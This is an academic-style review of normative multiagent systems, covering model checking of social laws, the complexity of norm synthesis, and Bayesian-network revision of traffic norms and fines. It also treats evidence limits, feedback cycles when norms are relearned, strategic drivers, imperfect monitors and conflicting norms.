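Dell'Anna and colleagues review how van der Hoek and others later recast this as a model-checking problem, in which a program determines whether a formula is true of a model. The designer states her objective in ATL, a logic for describing what groups of agents can achieve. To test a law, the program deletes the actions the law forbids from the model and checks whether the objective holds in what remains. This check takes polynomial time in the size of the model. Finding a suitable law is harder, because even 20 actions that the designer might forbid give 2²⁰, or about a million, possible laws.

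These laws have no memory, so they forbid the same actions whenever the same state occurs. *Normative Multiagent Systems* (Huang, Ruan and colleagues, 2016) shows that some objectives require a norm with memory. In a simple case from its proof, a producer makes one item at a time and two consumers, here called Ann and Ben, keep requesting it. The objective is that every request eventually succeeds. If a law without memory forbids serving Ann when both are waiting, she never gets anything, and the same is true for Ben. If it forbids neither, the producer may serve Ann every time and never serve Ben.

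Huang and colleagues solve this by adding normative states, which record whose turn it is. The model checker then works on pairs of a system state and a normative state. A conditional prohibition also has some memory, since it is either in force or not, but it cannot express this kind of turn-taking because it would have to allow serving Ann once and forbid serving her twice in a row. The designer would need to add a basic fact for whose turn it is.

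The table compares how hard it is to find a norm for different objectives. EXPTIME means that the running time may grow exponentially with the size of the input, 2EXPTIME that it may grow doubly exponentially, and 3EXPTIME triply exponentially. EXPTIME-complete problems are known to have no polynomial-time algorithm, which has not been proved for NP-complete problems.

| Norm to find | Assumption about the agents | Complexity |
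|---|---|---|
| Social law that keeps focal states reachable | they obey | NP-complete |
| Social law for a propositional objective | they obey | polynomial time |
| Social law for any ATL objective | they obey | NP-complete |
| Norm with memory for an objective about branching futures | they obey | EXPTIME-complete |
| Norm with memory for a temporal-logic objective in some equilibrium | they pursue known goals | 2EXPTIME-complete |
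| The same, in every equilibrium | they pursue known goals | in 3EXPTIME |

Even time polynomial in the size of the model can be too long, because the model grows exponentially with the number of agents. Ten vehicles, each with 100 possible states, have 10²⁰ joint states, and the highway logs contain 1,500 vehicles.

### Who complies

Huang and colleagues assume that all agents conform to the norm. In an open system this is often false, and full conformity can also defeat the objective. Suppose two cars face each other across a narrow bridge, and a rule forbids entering while another car is waiting at the opposite end. The objective is for both cars to cross, but if both obey the rule, neither can enter the bridge.

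| Who obeys | Result |
|---|---|
| Both drivers | both wait forever |
| One driver | the other crosses first, then the obedient driver crosses |
| Neither driver | they meet in the middle and block the bridge |

The objective is met only when exactly one driver obeys. A designer who checked only full compliance, perhaps assuming that more compliance is always better, would reject the rule and miss the case where it works. A rule that gives priority to one side would be better, since both drivers could obey it and still meet the objective.

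Knobbout and Dastani, among others, have studied reasoning under explicit assumptions about compliance. In the simplest version, the designer chooses which agents comply, deletes the forbidden actions from the model for those agents only, and checks the objective as before. With n agents there are 2ⁿ possible sets of compliant agents, so covering every set for ten agents requires 1,024 checks unless some agents are interchangeable.

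Which agents comply may depend on what they gain by complying. Perelli (2019), the source of the last two rows of the complexity table, looks for norms under which self-interested agents bring about the objective. The analysis uses Nash equilibrium, a choice of behaviour for every agent such that no agent would do better by changing only its own. A small game between two drivers shows why it matters whether the designer considers some equilibrium or all of them. Each cell gives driver 1's payoff, then driver 2's.

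| | Driver 2 slow | Driver 2 fast |
|---|---|---|
| Driver 1 slow | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Driver 1 fast | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both drivers drive slowly, they are in equilibrium, because a driver who speeds up alone gets 2 instead of 3. They are also in equilibrium if both drive fast, because a driver who slows down alone gets 0 instead of 1. If the objective is that both drive slowly, the first equilibrium meets it without a norm, but the drivers may be stuck in the second. A fine of more than 1 for driving fast removes the second equilibrium, because a driver who drives fast when the other does too would then get less than 0 and would prefer to slow down.

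The designer can calculate this fine only because she knows the payoffs. With black-box agents, she doesn't know their goals or which of them will comply, and she often doesn't know which actions are available to them. Dell'Anna adds a more general reservation about proofs, quoting the software engineer Lehman's remark that a program may be "formally correct but useless". A proof that a norm achieves the objective in a model applies to the real system only to the extent that the model is accurate.

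### Learning the model from traces

A program can estimate a model from a log by counting how often one state follows another. Suppose that, of the vehicles driving between 70 and 90 km/h in one kilometre, 60% stay in that range in the next, 30% rise above it and 10% drop below it. These frequencies describe traffic under the old rules, so to predict the effect of a 90 km/h limit, the program needs an assumption about what the 30% would do instead.

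If they behave like the other drivers, the remaining shares are about 86% for staying in the range and 14% for slowing down. If they all stay just below 90, the shares are 90% and 10%. Over nine such steps, a vehicle gets through without slowing down 25% of the time under the first assumption and 39% under the second. The log is consistent with both assumptions, because it contains no driver who wanted to speed up and was not allowed to.

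Another problem is that such a model follows one vehicle at a time. To predict a jam, it would have to include the positions and speeds of many vehicles together, and most of the possible combinations never occur in a log. A traffic simulator avoids this problem by assuming rules for how vehicles accelerate, brake and overtake. It can be a useful test bed, but the accuracy of its predictions depends on whether real drivers follow similar rules.

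Data from periods with different norms would help much more than a longer log from one period. If the designer has data from the same road under limits of 80, 90 and 100 km/h, she has some evidence about how drivers respond to a change. Several methods that revise norms at run time collect this kind of data.

### Revising norms while the system runs

*Runtime Norm Revision using Bayesian Networks*, an earlier paper by the DDNR researchers Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, did enforce revised norms and measure the objective. It used a simulation of the German city of Eichstätt with 450 streets and 1,200 intersections. The simulation had 600 cars by day and 300 by night, a tenth of them self-driving. The norms were obligations of two kinds. One specified which navigation service self-driving cars had to use, and the other specified whether junctions had to use adaptive traffic lights, static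 ones or priority lanes. The city could also leave either matter unregulated, which gives 12 possible sets of norms.

The city's two objectives were to keep the average journey below 2.5 times the optimal time and to have fewer than four accidents a day. There were four contexts, combining day or night with normal or extreme weather, and extreme weather lowered the maximum speed by a quarter. Each context could have any of 12 sets of norms, which gives 12⁴ = 20,736 configurations, of which the study used 84.

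A Bayesian network connects the contexts, the norms and the objectives. It consists of variables with arrows between them and, for each variable, a table of probabilities that depend on the variables pointing to it. Here each norm can be obeyed, violated or disabled. The program learns the tables from the simulation and can then estimate, for example, how likely the objectives are at night in normal weather when drivers obey a certain norm. When the estimates have settled and the probability of achieving the objectives is still below a threshold, the program finds the context with the worst results and revises the norms there:

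- If the objective is more likely when the norm is disabled, disable or relax the norm.
- If the norm is worth having but the objective is more likely when agents violate it, relax it.
- If the objective is more likely when agents obey the norm, find out whether they were probably obeying it when the objective failed. If they were violating it, strengthen or replace it. If they were obeying it, leave it alone or strengthen it.

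One algorithm, pureBN, applies these rules to every active norm. Another, stateBased, also uses how often agents comply overall and how often the objectives are achieved. Dell'Anna and colleagues compared both with three searches that did not use the network. All the searches tried configurations near the current one first. The table gives the average number of revisions before a search found an acceptable configuration. The last column, which is not in the study, gives the expected number if the program tried the 84 configurations in random order.

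| Required probability | Acceptable configurations | Searches without the network | pureBN | stateBased | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 | 77.1 | 64.9 | 79.7 | 27.3 |
| 0.40 | 8 | 22.4 | 11.9 | 5.1 | 8.4 |
| 0.37 | 15 | 15.5 | 3.0 | 0.8 | 4.3 |

The network helped when many configurations were acceptable. With the strictest threshold, only two were acceptable, and all the searches did much worse than a random order would have. Those two were unusually different from the rest, so a search that tried similar configurations first reached them late. A designer may still prefer small changes, because frequent large ones could confuse drivers.

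The best configurations achieved both objectives with a probability of only 0.54. The method can find the best of the available norms, but it cannot make them good enough to meet both objectives reliably. Each revision also requires enforcing new rules across a whole city until the estimates settle. A simulator can do this quickly, but 65 rounds on real streets would take more than five years if each lasted a month.

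The probabilities in the network are correlations, which can be the opposite of a norm's actual effect on the objectives. Dell'Anna gives the example of a simple policy in which the program relaxes a norm if the objectives are more likely to be achieved when agents violate it. The invented figures below show how this policy can go wrong. They cover 100 days, and each cell gives the number of days on which the objective was achieved out of the total for that group.

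| | Drivers mostly obey | Drivers mostly violate |
|---|---|---|
| Light traffic | 10 of 10 | 36 of 40 |
| Heavy traffic | 16 of 40 | 2 of 10 |
| All days | 26 of 50 | 38 of 50 |

Over all days, the objective is achieved 76% of the time when drivers violate the limit and 52% of the time when they obey it. But in both light and heavy traffic, it is achieved more often when they obey. The overall figures are misleading because drivers speed mainly when the road is clear, and a clear road also makes the objective easier to achieve. If traffic density is one of the program's contexts, the program avoids wrongly concluding that the limit hurts the objective. Otherwise it relaxes the limit, but it then measures the results and can reverse the change. This check comes from enforcement, since the network only suggests what to try next.

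The network also becomes unwieldy as the number of norms grows. With ten norms and three possible values for each, the table for one objective needs up to 3¹⁰ = 59,049 rows per context, and most rows will have little or no data.

### Revising the fine instead of the rule

The designer can also keep the rule and change the penalty. *Runtime Revision of Norms and Sanctions based on Agent Preferences* (Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, 2019) uses a Bayesian network and some knowledge of agents' preferences to revise the sanction for a single norm. In a traffic simulation, this method found suitable sanctions faster than searches without this information.

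An extension to several norms used a simulated two-lane ring road with a speed limit and a minimum following distance. Each type of driver would pay up to a set amount to break a rule. In one population, a quarter of the drivers would pay up to 2 units, another quarter up to 1, and the rest nothing. A fine of 1 therefore leaves 50% of drivers with a reason to violate the norm, a fine of 2 leaves 25%, and a fine of 3 leaves none. These are upper limits on the share who violate it, because a driver who is willing to pay may be stuck in traffic.

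Full compliance with an unsuitable norm can harm the objective, so the highest fine is not always the best. The program therefore used the network to decide whether there should be more or fewer violations, then used the drivers' price limits to choose a fine. In the hardest of 12 experiments, only three of the 256 combinations of fines across two traffic contexts were acceptable. The best search strategy found one after about 12 revisions on average, compared with an expected 63 for a random order.

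This result depends on an accurate estimate of what drivers will pay. DDNR does not use such estimates, so it is suitable for black-box agents, but without them it cannot predict how many drivers will obey the norm it produces.

### What the highway study enforced

In the highway study, Dell'Anna and colleagues enforced either the randomly chosen original norms or no norms at all. They did not enforce the revised norms, so the accuracy of those norms is evidence only that they fit the labelled traces, not that enforcing them would serve the objective.

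The runs provide evidence about the original norms, because each one shows how traffic behaved under the norm in force. On average, just over half of the journeys in a run with a single speed limit were good. In the best run, 89% of journeys were good and complied with the limit. Since the simulated vehicles came from the same mixture every time, the high share is probably due largely to that limit. A designer with the logs from all 100 of these runs could enforce the same limit again and check whether the result holds, without learning anything from individual traces.

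The researchers could run the missing experiment simply by rerunning the simulator for each of the 100 original norms, with the revised norm in force and the same vehicles arriving at the same times. They could then compare the share of good journeys under the original norm, the revised norm and no norm. In future work, they plan to build DDNR into the earlier framework for run-time revision, which would make this comparison part of the method.

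### No evidence for a looser rule

It can be impossible to judge a looser norm from a log collected under a strict one. Suppose all drivers obey a speed limit of 60 km/h. They need at least 600 seconds for the ten kilometres, so every journey misses the time limit. Two highways could both produce this log even if vehicles at 90 km/h would stay under the emissions cap on one and exceed it on the other. The designer should raise the speed limit on the first highway and perhaps look for a different solution on the second, but no algorithm can determine from the log which highway produced it.

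Drivers who ignore the limit could supply the missing evidence, unless they are stuck behind drivers who obey it, as in some of the highway simulations. The designer can also obtain it by raising the limit on randomly chosen days. Raising it for randomly chosen vehicles would be less informative, because a fast vehicle among slow ones faces different traffic than it would if the others were fast too. However, randomising by day requires many days. If the objective is achieved on 50% of days under the old limit and would be achieved on 70% under the new one, a standard statistical test needs about 93 days of each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Having thousands of journeys per day does not reduce this number if the evaluator records only whether the day as a whole was good. Recording the share of good journeys would give her more information per day.

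### Relearning after every change

A designer may try to deal with changing behaviour by collecting new traces after each revision and learning again. Research on performative prediction studies this situation, in which using a prediction changes what it predicts. Let D(n) be the labelled traffic that results when norm n is in force. Each round of relearning replaces the current norm n with the norm that best fits D(n), and enforces the new norm. A norm is stable if it is the best fit for the traffic it produces.

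A standard theorem in this field guarantees that relearning converges to a stable predictor if the error is a smooth, bowl-shaped function of the predictor's settings and a small change in the settings causes a small enough change in behaviour. Norms do not meet the first condition when error is measured by accuracy. For example, if ten cars drove at 91 km/h, raising the limit from 90 to 91 changes ten verdicts, while raising it from 92 to 93 may change none.

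Without these conditions, relearning can cycle through the same prohibitions. Suppose 100 drivers can take either of two streets, and a street becomes congested when more than 60 use it, so an even split would avoid congestion. At first 80 drivers use North Street, where all journeys are bad, and 20 use South Street, where all are good. A ban on North Street fits this log perfectly. Once it is in force, all 100 drivers use South Street and every journey is bad, so a ban on South Street fits the new log perfectly. If the designer replaces the old ban with the new one, everyone moves to North Street and the cycle repeats.

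A stable norm can serve the objective just as poorly. After the designer in the opening example enforced the 90 km/h limit, 50 journeys were good and 50 were too slow. Suppose the slow ones never exceeded 80 km/h and all the good ones did. A limit of 80 would forbid all the good journeys and none of the bad ones. Lower limits would forbid some or all of the bad journeys too, but would get at most half of the verdicts right, and the current limit already gets half right. Higher limits would give the same verdicts as the current one, since nobody in the new log drove faster than 90. No limit is more accurate than the current one, so DDNR keeps it, even though there were more good journeys before it was enforced.

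The underlying problem is that relearning aims at accuracy, whereas the designer wants a norm n for which D(n) contains many good journeys. She can look for one by recording which norm was in force in each period and comparing the results. If she tries several norms in random order and keeps the one with the best results, that norm is the best of those she tried, up to sampling error. Norms she has not tried may be better, and the comparison becomes outdated if the drivers or the traffic change.

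### Drivers who adapt to the rule

Agents may also change their behaviour only as much as the rule requires. In a 2018 paper on norm revision, Dell'Anna and colleagues discuss a street with a 50 km/h limit meant to keep neighbourhood noise low. Drivers may accelerate as soon as they leave the street, and the acceleration is also noisy. They suggest extending the rule to the surrounding area and keeping it in force until the vehicle is a kilometre away. A log recorded before the limit was introduced would not show this acceleration, because drivers would be accelerating in response to the limit ending.

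Research on strategic classification deals with people who change what a classifier measures to get a better verdict. Suppose driving above 100 km/h is harmful, but drivers know where the speed sensors are and can brake just before them. If braking lowers the recorded speed by up to 10 km/h, a designer who wants to catch everyone above 100 has to set the threshold at 90. She then also fines drivers who travel at 95 and do not brake.

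To choose this margin, the designer needs to know how much drivers can alter their recorded behaviour and what they lose by doing so. For black-box agents, she has to estimate both from how they respond to a rule, which again means enforcing one first. Moving the sensors or measuring average speed over a longer distance may be a better remedy than a stricter norm, because drivers can then lower their measured speed only by driving more slowly.

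### Monitors that miss violations

A monitor that misses violations weakens the sanction. If it detects one violation in five and the fine is €100, a driver who considers only the average cost will treat the fine as €20. A €500 fine would restore the original deterrent, but it may be unfair to the few drivers who are caught, and some of them may be unable to pay it.

Missed violations also distort the data. Suppose a limit of 90 km/h correctly separates the 60 good and 40 bad journeys in a log, but the monitor underestimates the speed of ten bad ones and records them at 85. The limit now seems to allow ten bad journeys, so its measured accuracy is 90%. This error may lead a learner to lower the limit to 80 if few good journeys were between 80 and 90.

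Alechina, Dastani and Logan instead adapt the norm to the monitor. If a rule forbids trucks to exceed 15 mph but the monitor can detect only speeds above 20, the designer can enforce a limit of 20. Every truck the monitor reports has then also broken the original rule, though trucks travelling between 15 and 20 mph go unpunished. Their method looks for an approximation of the norm that lets the monitor detect as many of the original violations as possible.

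The Bayesian-network study assumes a perfect monitor, but Dell'Anna and colleagues suggest adding a layer to the network that separates what happened from what the sensors reported. If the monitor detects 75% of violations and raises no false alarms, a reported violation rate of 30% implies a true rate of 40%. This corrects the overall rate but does not identify the drivers who escaped detection. Dell'Anna, Dalpiaz and Dastani tested a related method for revising software requirements and found, in simulation, that it coped well with random noise in the data. A sensor that consistently underestimates the speed of fast vehicles could do more damage, because its errors would not cancel out.

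### Learned norms that conflict

Two norms conflict if there is a situation in which an agent cannot obey both. Suppose a bridge leads straight into a junction. In the log, cars that stop on the bridge are hit from behind, and cars that enter the junction while it is occupied are hit from the side. A learner produces one prohibition for each behaviour. A driver who is already on the bridge when the junction becomes occupied must break one of them.

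The conflict does not reduce the norms' accuracy. Every driver in this position did one of the two forbidden things, and if all of them had collisions, the norms classify their journeys correctly. The drivers will probably choose the violation with the lower fine. If the fine is €100 for stopping and €50 for entering the junction, they have a reason to enter, even if side collisions are more dangerous.

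The designer could give one norm priority, but a third rule that prohibits drivers from entering the bridge unless there is room beyond the junction would be better, because a driver can obey it before the conflict arises. The learner can find such a rule only if its vocabulary includes a fact about the space ahead.

Two norms can also affect each other when agents can obey both. In dense traffic, a driver who keeps a longer distance usually has to slow down, so a distance rule may make a speed limit unnecessary or make a moderate limit cause delays. Dell'Anna and colleagues leave both conflicts between norms and these interactions to future work.

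A designer can search a log for possible conflicts without a model of the agents. A program checks each recorded state and reports it for inspection if every recorded next state violates at least one norm. A reported state may not be a real conflict, because drivers may have had a permitted option that nobody used. The program also cannot report situations that never occurred in the log, including those that arise only because drivers have started to obey the new norms.
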